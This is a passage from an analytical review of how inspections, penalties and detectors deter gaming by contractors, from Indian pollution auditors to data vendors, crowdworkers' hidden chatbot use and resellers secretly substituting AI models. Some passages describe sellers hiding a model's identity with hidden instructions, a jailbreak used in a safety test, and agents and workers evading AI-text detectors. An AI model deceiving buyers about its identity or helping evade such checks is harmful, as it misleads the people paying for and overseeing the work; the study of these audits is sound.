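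Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than filing a report without measurements. An auditor who did not fear detection would have earned more by continuing to make up readings. Duflo and colleagues also cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

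The evidence for accuracy pay is stronger. Pollution readings in audit reports from the reformed plants fell during the first year, then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began at the start of the second. But the researchers didn't randomly assign accuracy pay, so another change at that time could have contributed.

Repeat measurements may also have improved accuracy on their own. Late in the experiment, the researchers began repeating readings at plants under the old system. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated then became more accurate at those plants, perhaps because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

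No comparable evidence isolates the effect of the random choice of auditors or of the central fund. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business, and repeat measurements would do little to counter this. Without repeat measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side. The argument is plausible, but it rests on economic reasoning rather than the data.

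Under the old system, dishonest auditors could already lose their certification, a severe penalty, yet dishonesty was common. Few people checked the auditors, so they were unlikely to be punished. A developer that writes a large penalty into a vendor's contract but never samples the vendor's work could expect a similar result.

### Clothing orders that went elsewhere

Clothing factories sometimes pass an order to another factory without telling the buyer. The practice drew attention in 2013, when the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Major brands whose clothes were being made there said they hadn't placed orders with its factories.

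*Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) uses records from a middleman that places orders with factories in several Asian countries. The records cover 32,477 orders at 226 factories over eight months in 2013 and 2014. The factories passed 36.4% of the orders to facilities not on the middleman's approved list. Such a facility isn't necessarily unsafe, but the buyer can't monitor conditions there.

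Most factories followed a consistent policy. Of the 226 factories, 128 never subcontracted without permission, 26 did so with every order and 72 did so with some. A factory that had subcontracted its previous order without permission was 31 percentage points more likely to do the same with the next one. This could be because orders that arrive close together face the same backlog, or because a factory decides about several similar orders at once.

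Low prices had a smaller effect. When an order paid 25% less than the factory usually received for that type of garment, the chance of unauthorised subcontracting rose by at least 3.3 percentage points, or about 9% of the average rate. Causation could run the other way if buyers offer less to factories they suspect of subcontracting. Caro and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the prices of earlier orders in their estimates, but the study is still observational.

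Orders for major brands were about 8 percentage points less likely to be subcontracted, although these brands placed only about 2% of the orders. Orders with more time were more likely to be subcontracted than those with tight deadlines, perhaps because the less urgent orders were often for basic garments that small workshops can make. Caro and colleagues found no clear effect when an order was outside a factory's usual line of work.

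The study also tested whether a buyer could have predicted that a factory would subcontract an order. A simple model that used each factory's past behaviour and the features of the order was right about 82% to 85% of the time. Without the factory's past behaviour, accuracy fell to between 51% and 67%, only a few points better than always guessing that the factory would do the work itself. A buyer deciding where to look should therefore start with factories that have subcontracted before.

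The study can't show whether penalties would help, because the middleman imposed none. Suppliers didn't know the middleman was recording their subcontracting, and they told its quality inspectors where to find the goods, as they always had. A fine might have led some factories to do the work themselves and others to hide their subcontracting. If many hid it, recorded subcontracting would fall more than actual subcontracting, and the buyer would lose its best source of information.

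The absence of penalties also limits how far the price result generalizes. In Plambeck and Taylor's model of suppliers that hide faults from auditors, a lower price can make a supplier more careful. Caro and colleagues observed the opposite, but they note that their suppliers had little reason to hide anything. In a similar setting, a developer that pushes down a vendor's price should expect somewhat more undisclosed subcontracting. The effect in clothing was modest, though, and paying the usual price would probably not stop a vendor that already subcontracts all its work from doing so.

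### When audits discourage the better procedure

Audits can also change which kind of work people choose to do. Chilean public bodies buy goods mainly through open auctions or direct contracts with a supplier they pick. The government had been promoting auctions because they are more transparent and competitive. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) examines how public bodies bought goods after an audit. Chile's audit agency scored public bodies and audited more of those above certain cutoffs. Bodies just above and just below a cutoff were otherwise similar, so the economists could estimate the effect of an audit by comparing them.

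After an audit, public bodies used fewer auctions and more direct contracts. Fewer suppliers competed, and contracts more often went to small firms, local firms and firms that had sold to the same body before. Prices also appeared to rise for the products the economists could compare. Officials must select one of 21 justifications for a direct contract, according to *Can Audits Backfire?* (2019), an earlier summary of the research. In the later analysis, "emergency", the justification most prone to overuse, accounted for more than half of the shift to direct contracts.

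The auditors' checklist appears to explain this result. It had 53 possible checks that focused on auctions and only four to seven for direct contracts. Not every check applied each time, but in a set of more detailed audits, auctions still underwent more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and produced twice as many detected infractions. Extra checks can raise the number of detected infractions even when officials are equally careful. If an official has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step, a procedure with 5 checked steps has about a 10% chance of at least one infraction, and a procedure with 53 has about a 66% chance.

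Formal sanctions were rare, but officials worried about their careers and reputations. In a survey, 73% of respondents considered the overall consequences of an infraction at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. Gerardino and colleagues suggest better audit protocols, or different audit rates and penalties for the two procedures.

A developer could make the same mistake by fining a vendor for every irregularity in its records. If one of the vendor's teams logs each worker's edits and another submits only finished answers, the team with detailed logs will show more irregularities, and the vendor will have a reason to send more work to the other team. Counting faults per check, or fining missing records as heavily as bad ones, would reduce that incentive.

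### How well the findings fit AI contractors

Inspections in the laboratory games were expensive relative to what the inspector gained from a catch. An inspection cost half of the reward for a catch in Rauhut's 2009 experiment and three quarters of the withheld wage in the repeated game, so the predicted cheating rates were 50% and 75%. In the running example of a data vendor, the predicted gaming rate is 5%, so reviewers would find nothing wrong in 19 out of 20 tasks. These experiments don't show whether people keep inspecting carefully when they find cheating so rarely.

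Participants in these two games also learned after each round what their partner had done, even if they hadn't inspected. A vendor that skips an inspection may never find that out. Its managers would have less to learn from and could keep checking too much or too little for a long time.

The Gujarat reform had a different advantage, since a second instrument could measure the same pollutant at the same place. A second person who rates a chatbot's answer offers only another opinion. However, the reform based accuracy pay on how auditors ranked by their average difference from the second readings over several pollutants, so it didn't require proof that any single reading was false. A developer could similarly rank vendors by how often their ratings differ from those of its own trusted raters, averaged over many tasks. This would reward agreement but not necessarily honesty, since raters who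 consult the same chatbot also agree.

Repeated dealings should help developers that keep the same vendors for years, and vendors that keep the same workers. Crowdworkers who meet a new client with each task are more like the randomly matched players in Leipzig. In the clothing data, past behaviour was the best guide to future behaviour, but secrecy in the data trade makes it hard for a new client to obtain a vendor's record. An honest vendor also gains less from a good record if the next client can't see it.

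Ability to pay may be the biggest difference between the laboratory and data work. The potential thieves in Leipzig started with an average of 22 euros, so they could pay penalties, whereas many data workers could pay very little. The Gujarat scheme avoided this problem by keeping the entire incentive within the fee, so the least accurate auditors earned less than the others but never had to pay anything back. Vendors with few assets could work under such a scheme, and so could workers if the lowest rate were still a fair wage.

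None of these studies includes a party that pays a penalty and then recovers it from someone further down the chain, so none directly tests pass-through. The Gujarat experiment comes closest. It changed the incentives of the auditors, who stood between the regulator and the plants, but left the plants' own penalties unchanged. Both false reports and pollution fell. By analogy, a developer might reduce gaming more by holding the monitor accountable for missed faults than by fining workers more. But the auditors in Gujarat were separate from the plants, while a data vendor both checks the work and sells it. To copy the reform, a developer would need to choose and pay an outside reviewer, and have someone else recheck a sample of the reviewer's decisions.

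## Measurements of hidden chatbot use and hidden model substitution

Researchers have to infer whether a person or a chatbot wrote an answer, or which model produced a reply that a customer paid for, because no instrument like those in Gujarat can show this. They can examine the text, look at what a worker did on the page, or compare a batch of replies with replies from a known model. The accuracy of these methods limits what a buyer can find by inspecting and whom the buyer can fairly penalise.

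### The first estimates from crowd work

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical research abstracts in about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Off-the-shelf detectors did badly on such texts. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on human summaries from an earlier study, which had set the same task before ChatGPT existed. The classifier was right about 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen.

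They then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries to estimate the probability that each was machine-written. It gave 21 summaries (46%) a probability above 50% and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%, which produced the published estimate of 33–46%. Because the sample is so small, the uncertainty is wider than that range, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

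Keystroke records served as a check on the classifier. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. It labeled as synthetic 10 of the 13 summaries that involved pasting but shared little text with the original abstract. These labels are consistent with the keystroke records, but five typed summaries are a weak test. A classifier that mislabeled one in five human summaries as synthetic would still label all five correctly about a third of the time.

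A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the task to 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for academic research, and estimated that 33–35% of summaries were synthetic. Nobody had asked these workers not to use a chatbot, so the figures don't measure cheating. They also don't measure chatbot use in crowd work generally, because summarising is an easy job to hand to a chatbot.

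### Requests and obstacles

The same paper reports a test of prevention on another 720 workers. Some got no request about chatbots, some got an indirect request to use their own words, and some got a direct request not to use a chatbot. The page was either normal, showed the abstract as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. The classifier's estimates of chatbot use were:

| | Normal page | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
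|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut chatbot use by a little over 40%. The indirect request had no clear effect across the whole experiment.

None of these measures was a penalty. In the inspection game, an obstacle reduces g, the effort a worker saves by gaming, so a vendor could deter gaming with fewer inspections or a smaller penalty. Workers who knew that researchers were measuring chatbot use were no less likely to use a chatbot, although this comparison was not randomised.

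Prevention also had side effects. Workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's key terms in the summaries that the classifier labeled human. Synthetic summaries kept more key terms than human ones (40% against 31%) but resembled one another more. A buyer who scored summaries by their key terms would therefore reward workers for using a chatbot. Blocking paste also removes one of the best signs of chatbot use.

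In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tried similar measures in a short survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. Their main rule flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged people who pasted something for every open question or admitted to using a chatbot. The rules flagged 8% of 50 workers on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Both groups had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating did not guarantee unaided work.

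On Prolific, a direct request reduced the flagged share from 8% to zero, but this was only a drop from four people to none and could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for another 51 workers, which seems to have moved many of them to other ways of gaming the task. At least 27% still appeared to use a chatbot, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. About 14% sent no keystroke records, probably because they had disabled the code that collected them.

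### What workers' chat histories show

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used chat histories to identify AI use instead of guessing from the submitted text. They studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, had donated their chat histories to an earlier, unrelated study, and later shared their Prolific records. The researchers matched chats to submissions by time, and a language model judged whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer.

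The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1.0% of them, and the rate showed no clear trend. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 21 people, the top 5%, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. A rough calculation from the paper's totals suggests that these 21 used it for only about one in 20 of their submissions.

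Researchers almost never refused to pay, approving 99.6% of chatbot-assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. For 60 of the assisted submissions, the chat showed that the study had banned AI, and researchers paid for all 60.

The inspection game predicts that when the risk of a penalty is this low, everyone will game whenever it saves effort. Most workers didn't game, perhaps because a chatbot saves little effort on most studies. Clicking a rating is usually quicker than pasting the question into a chatbot. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid submissions, which fits this explanation, although using a chatbot may have lengthened some of them. Many workers may also prefer to answer honestly.

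The 1% figure could be too low, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services more than once a month and the study didn't include those chats. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT regularly. Some of the 767 people who had donated chats declined to share their Prolific records, though they used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The figure is weak evidence about chatbot use at data vendors, whose workers often write long answers under time pressure and so have more to gain from a chatbot.

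Asking workers about chatbot use is less reliable than observing them. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% said that they had ever used AI to help with a study. The estimate was 14% with an indirect method, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true, so that nobody can tell which ones. But 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If these users resembled the workers who had shared their histories, at least 43% of all respondents had used it on a study. In the 2023 prevention test, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of chatbot use admitted it.

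### Text detectors and false alarms

A vendor rarely has its workers' chat histories, so it may turn to software meant to detect AI-written text. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, tested this approach on seven surveys, four from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. People must have written the 2021 answers, so any that a detector flags are false alarms.

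When asked whether each answer was machine-written, GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 31% of the later answers and 6% of the earlier ones. The false-alarm rate varied from 1% to 14% between surveys, so a rate measured on one task may not hold for another. GPT-4 and GPT-4o flagged more than 40% of the 2021 answers. Another method compared each answer with chatbot answers generated in advance and flagged only close matches. At its strictest setting, it flagged 0.2% of the earlier answers and 2% of the later ones, so it raised few false alarms but probably missed most chatbot use.

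The reliability of a flag also depends on how common gaming is. Suppose workers use a chatbot for 1% of 10,000 answers, and a detector catches all of these but also flags 6% of honest answers. It flags 100 gamed answers and 594 honest ones, so about 86% of its flags are false. If workers game 30% of answers, only about 12% are false. Penalties that reduce gaming would therefore increase the share of flags that are false.

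Workers who try to hide their chatbot use are harder to catch. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing detectors easily spot naive use but do little better than chance against AI agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining several traces of the agents' behaviour improved detection, though careful instructions to an agent can remove any one trace.

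Text detectors cannot help when the answer is a rating or a choice between two replies. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions included answers of this kind, which Prolific's detector does not screen. Raters who consult the same chatbot also tend to agree with each other, which makes them look reliable. To correct for this, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score workers by how much their choices agree with other workers' choices after allowing for a chatbot's answers to the same questions. If two workers agree only where the chatbot agrees with both, their agreement adds little to their scores. The buyer must know which chatbots to allow for, and an honest worker whose choices happen to match a chatbot's could still get a low score.

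### Testing a seller of model access

A firm that buys access to a model knows that a model wrote the reply but not which one. The simplest test is to ask the model its name, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a seller can defeat this with a hidden instruction to claim another identity. Standard exam questions are a better test, but a seller can recognise them and use the advertised model only for those. These questions also fail to detect quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and a quantised copy scored 77.8%.

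Other tests compare many replies statistically. The buyer sends the same prompts to the seller and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the replies are within each set and between the sets. If the same model wrote both sets, replies should be as similar between sets as within them. The buyer shuffles the replies between the sets many times to see how large a gap could arise by chance. Cai and colleagues found that this test could detect complete substitution of a large model, but did no better than chance when only 20% of replies came from a quantised copy.

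Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one reply per prompt from the seller. The buyer generates 100 replies to the same prompt with its own copy of the model and scores every reply by how unexpected its words are to that model. It then finds where the seller's reply ranks among the 100. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its rank is 0.83. With the advertised model, ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. For n prompts with the ranks in ascending order r₁ to rₙ, the test measures unevenness by

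ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)².

A large value suggests a different model or different settings. Because the prompts can be ordinary requests, the seller can't easily recognise an audit.

In most of the paper's comparisons, the rank test detected substitution better than the similarity test, but neither reliably detected milder quantisation of two of the three models tested. Both tests also found differences at commercial providers, but such differences don't prove substitution. The similarity test rejected one provider every time because its replies lacked a leading space. After the researchers restored the space, the test rejected that provider only about a fifth of the time.

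Honest differences like this are the main subject of Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October. Honest sellers may choose different temperatures, which control how random a model's word choices are, or discourage repetition, usually without telling the buyer. Such settings shift all the replies together, whereas occasional substitution produces a few replies that stand out from the rest. For each reply, the buyer uses its own copy of the model to calculate

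z = (actual surprise − expected surprise)/(standard deviation of surprise),

where surprise is higher for words that the model considers unlikely. It picks the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, which removes most of the common shift. It then counts the replies with z above 3 and flags the seller if there are more than honest settings would normally produce. Depending on the model and type of request, the limit was between 5 and 8 out of 200 replies.

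An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Across 26 honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and all but three services had rates below 1%. The table shows how often an audit caught a seller that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of requests.

| Model used for 10% of requests | Short replies, fixed settings | Longer replies, seller's default settings |
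|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

When the advertised model was Gemma-4-31B, the audit detected each of three substitutes in at least 89% of cases. It is poor at detecting substitution with the previous version of the advertised model. In the case with a 0% detection rate, doubling the number of requests or substituting a quarter of them had almost no effect on the rate.

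When Mei and colleagues calibrated the similarity and rank tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither detected 10% substitution in short replies. They had adapted both tests themselves, and the tests' developers might have made different choices. But the result shows that a dishonest seller can escape detection more easily when a test allows for many honest settings. A contract that required sellers to disclose their settings could reduce this problem, because the buyer would have fewer possibilities to allow for.

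The rank test and API-TAIL require the buyer to run the advertised model itself, so they work only for models with downloadable weights. A buyer of a closed model has to compare a reseller with the developer's official service.

### Unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, first published in March 2026) looked for hidden model substitution in services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get them. Customers use these services because they are cheaper or because the official service isn't available in their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. The operators of 15 services weren't transparent about their identity, and four of the 17 services have since closed.

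The researchers audited three of the resellers between September and December 2025, testing eight models at each. The largest gap was in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each reseller. Its accuracy on legal questions was at least 40 percentage points lower through the resellers. Other models often lost much less accuracy, and one reseller's average loss on mathematics and science was under 3 points. In a safety test using one technique for getting around safeguards, Gemini's harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a researcher who used the resellers would have underestimated the danger.

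To identify the models, the researchers used a fingerprinting program, which sends chosen prompts to a model and finds the known model with the most similar replies. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, although one of the resellers charged the full official price.

Chance errors are unlikely to explain most of these mismatches. In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 cases would produce about one false alarm. However, the trial covered only three honest services, which the researchers had set up themselves, and a real reseller's unusual settings might cause false alarms more often.

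Some mismatches also don't look like attempts to save money. One reseller's GPT-4o Mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5 Mini matched the larger GPT-5. The supposed GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest. That is implausible for such a small model, since Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved only 3% of the problems when the researchers tested it alone. Perhaps the resellers sent some requests to the real GPT-5, or the fingerprint was wrong.

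Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model at all three resellers despite its poor medical and legal scores, so a buyer that checked only the model's identity would have missed the worst service in the study. The researchers suggest that the resellers may have used the real model but limited how long it could reason.

The evidence is therefore strong that many customers did not get the service they paid for, but weaker on which model they got. The study calls a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but says this doesn't establish intent. A reseller may have bought access from another reseller and been deceived itself. The study also found no link between price and lost accuracy, but 24 cases are too few to rule one out.

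### How much error a fair penalty can bear

As in Agarwal and colleagues' model of faulty reviews, deterrence depends on the gap between d, the share of gamed work that fails an inspection, and f, the share of honest work that fails. With an inspection rate of m and a penalty of P, gaming stops paying when

m × P × (d − f) = g.

An honest worker then loses m × P × f per task on average, which equals

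g × f/(d − f).

Whatever combination of penalty and inspection rate the vendor chooses, the cost to honest workers depends only on the gain from gaming and the accuracy of the test. If gaming saves 40 cents and the test catches 80% of gamed work, a false-alarm rate of 6% costs an honest worker about 3 cents per task. At a false-alarm rate of 42%, roughly GPT-4's rate on the 2021 surveys, the cost is 44 cents, which is more than gaming would have saved.

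The same formula applies to sellers. An API-TAIL audit that catches 69% of cheats and wrongly flags 6.9% of honest sellers costs an honest seller about 11% of what it would have saved by substituting. If the audit catches nobody, as with the older Qwen model above, no penalty deters substitution. The buyer would then have to rely on payment by results, which can remove the motive to substitute.

Combining several checks can reduce random errors. Suppose a detector catches 80% of gamed answers and wrongly flags 6% of honest ones, and a vendor acts only when the detector flags at least 5 of a worker's 20 answers. If errors are independent, the vendor accuses about 0.6% of honest workers and 97% of those who use a chatbot for half their answers. A worker who used one for 5% of answers, like the heaviest users on Prolific, would usually escape detection unless the vendor had hundreds of answers.

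But errors often aren't independent. A person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may trigger the detector repeatedly. One seller openly adds its own instructions to every request, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. Repeating the test would only make a buyer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Before imposing a severe penalty, a vendor needs a different kind of evidence, such as a paste record that includes text from ChatGPT's menus, which Xu and Malkin found in one case.

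A statistical audit of a seller can't identify which replies came from the wrong model. API-TAIL's limit allows several odd replies from an honest seller, and a single rank in the rank test is not informative by itself. Hardware that certifies which program it is running could prove which model produced each reply, but the seller has to agree to install it. Cai and colleagues found that such hardware reduced total output by less than 3% when it handled 64 requests at once.

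These limits matter when a vendor passes a penalty on to its workers. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 answers and the same detector flags 200 of them. Allowing for the detector's known error rates, the developer can estimate that chatbots wrote about 19% of the batch, which may justify paying the vendor less. But workers wrote about 49 of the 200 flagged answers themselves. If the vendor recovers the money by charging workers for each flagged answer, about a quarter of the charges fall on honest work, while some of the workers who used a chatbot pay nothing.

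## Case reports from data vendors and from firms passing on AI-written work

Surveys and audits can estimate how common gaming is, but journalists' investigations and court records are more likely to show why a particular vendor or client failed to catch it. These cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because they mostly involve people who got caught. Many of the workers also speak anonymously, so outsiders can't check their accounts, and none of the cases can be compared with a similar firm that used different penalties.

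### Checks on the people who rate ChatGPT

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work of hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations for an effort called Project Lily. A contractor reads a user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, and then rates and critiques several replies from ChatGPT. Another chatbot could do all of this in seconds. But a contractor who used one would spoil the rating and give an outside service the user's conversation, which may contain personal details that OpenAI's privacy filter has missed.

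Other contractors review the raters' work and look for AI use. Cox obtained instructions for these reviewers, which forbid GPTZero and all other detection software as unreliable. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even to translate or to correct the grammar of their feedback. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and work that took suspiciously little time, and they have to judge the overall pattern rather than any one clue. People who are unsure post examples in a Slack channel and ask whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

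The ban on detectors makes sense given their error rates, but human reviewers can make the same mistakes, because the work of a fast worker with a repetitive style looks much like a chatbot's. Agreement among reviewers doesn't prove them right, since they see the same text and may never learn whether AI wrote it. A vendor could measure its reviewers' accuracy by giving them answers whose origin it knows, as in Rahman's scheme for testing monitors.

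Reviewers also withhold their reasons from the worker to avoid revealing which signs of AI use they look for, which means an honest worker can't rebut the accusation or avoid the next one. But these signs are already fairly well known. HuffPost Greece summarises New Scientist interviews with data workers who described, under false names, how they used chatbots on the job. One of them, "Alice", tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs and believes that vendors catch only the most careless people.

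If Alice is right, vendors have a misleading picture of who games the system. Suppose 100 workers use chatbots carelessly and another 100 use them but take care to hide it, and reviewers catch half of the first group but only 2% of the second. Of the 52 people they catch, 50 are careless. The reviewers would probably conclude that they know what cheating looks like, although they missed 98 of the 100 who tried to hide it.

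Mercor, one of the vendors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. One contractor who admitted to using AI showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that AI use is about the only thing that gets people removed quickly, and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Some OpenAI projects have more than 10,000 contractors, so "tons" could mean 1% of the workforce or a much larger share.

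The threat of removal deters a worker more when the work would otherwise have lasted longer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, follows a writer called "Katya" who joined Mercor. She had to pass a background check and install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed her tasks, which each took several hours. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over. Suppose a worker earns $50 an hour for 20 hours a week and has no other work. If removed, that worker would lose $10,000 with ten weeks left on the project, but only $1,000 with one week left. In the inspection game, the vendor would need to inspect ten times as much work in the second case to deter the same gaming.

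### Why workers use chatbots

Alice blames the contracts, arguing that companies that want good data should stop offering starvation wages for projects that end without warning. Pay varies widely. International Business Times Australia mentions reports of more than $50 an hour for some ChatGPT rating work, whereas the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median of $15 among 160 American data workers. About two thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. More than half of those given estimated completion times for their tasks felt that the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond.

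The contractor with the termination letter gave a different reason, saying that the work brought no joy and AI provided "a little boost". Higher pay might not have helped much here, although the contractor would have lost more money by being dismissed.

"Carol", another worker in the New Scientist interviews, first asked a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She then found it easier to run everything through a chatbot. She now uses one model to write scenarios and another to produce the accompanying files.

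Carol's account suggests a reason to use a chatbot that the inspection game leaves out. A vendor penalises honest mistakes as well as gaming, and a chatbot may help a worker avoid those mistakes. If a failed quality check costs a worker $100, and using a chatbot cuts the chance of failing from 5% to 2%, the chatbot saves the worker an average of $3 per task, as well as time. Raising the penalty for errors would make gaming more attractive unless the penalty for AI use rose too. According to Bianet, workers on one project worried openly that they could lose their jobs over a single poorly rated task.

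The third worker, "Bob", used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job that required him to catch others doing the same. He said that managers wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. A monitor that can't commit to an inspection rate might behave this way, but the managers may just have disagreed with each other. Bob's employer used a tool that took screenshots of workers' computers at random moments. He checked the screenshots for chatbots in open tabs and minimised windows, and even the names of desktop folders could reveal AI use.

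A screenshot of ChatGPT on a worker's computer is better evidence of AI use than a suspicious writing style, although workers can avoid detection by using a chatbot on a phone. Screenshots also capture whatever else is on the screen. Bianet reports that Mercor faced several lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed screenshots of workers' computers, recorded interviews and facial data. In the same month, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about invasive screen monitoring, unpaid waiting time and other complaints. The cost of an inspection therefore includes the legal risk of keeping the evidence as well as reviewers' wages.

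### A rater who chose the worst answers

A contractor who had trained models for several companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. Choosing at random saves effort, but sabotage doesn't, because the rater has to read the answers to find the worst one. A vendor that makes honest work easier or better paid might therefore reduce careless rating without affecting sabotage.

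Sabotage does more damage per rating than random answering. Suppose five people compare two answers, the majority decides, and each careful rater picks the better answer 80% of the time. If all five are careful, the majority is right about 94% of the time. This falls to 90% if one of them chooses at random, and to 85% if one deliberately picks the answer that seems worse. The saboteur is also easier to find, because agreeing with known correct answers only 20% of the time stands out more than agreeing half the time. A saboteur who does this only occasionally would be much harder to detect.

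The contractor doubted that it made much difference, given how many others were rating. Training on chatbot text can make later models deteriorate badly, but Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham similarly told New Scientist that deterioration that severe probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data can prevent it.

### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI allegedly hired contractors faster than it could check them. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises internal documents the magazine Inc. obtained, which cover 11 months in 2023 and 2024, when Scale AI was recruiting experts to help train Google's models. Contractors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Former contractors said that many of them still got paid because there weren't enough staff to track them down. A former manager said that nobody verified the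 degrees clients had asked for, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team.

The response was crude. Guidance advised supervisors to use ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector of a kind that OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to use. Other memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would punish honest workers along with the cheats. Some people returned after a ban by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. If half of all banned workers can return at once, workers lose half as much from a ban on average, so the vendor must inspect twice as much work to deter the same gaming.

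TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets that listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". The files also identified contractors whom Scale AI had banned by mistake.

Scale AI disputed Inc.'s story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true. If the safeguards worked, Scale AI paid for work it then threw away, and if they failed, Google bought some of the spam.

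Meta's later experience suggests that owning part of a vendor doesn't guarantee good data. Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* cites several sources who said researchers in one of Meta's AI labs considered Scale AI's data low quality and preferred its rivals Surge and Mercor. However, Scale AI had built its business on cheap labour for simple tasks, so the low quality may reflect a lack of expertise among its workers rather than dishonesty.

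### Faulty training environments

Data vendors also sell training environments for AI agents. An environment might be a copy of a holiday rental website, where a model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A grader, usually a program, scores each attempt, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at vendors and AI labs about this trade. One lab researcher complained that vendors have AI write buggy copies of websites, and so offer a large number of useless environments. Another wondered how to make sure the contractors who write tasks aren't just using language models.

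A bad task can cost its buyer far more than its price. Several interviewees put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, while the startup Mechanize estimates that training on one task uses about $2,400 of computing. If a $500 task proves useless after training, a full refund returns only about 17% of the $2,900 the buyer has spent. A vendor that risks only a refund therefore has too little reason to test its work. A faulty task may also affect several labs, because exclusive rights cost four to five times as much and some buyers do without them.

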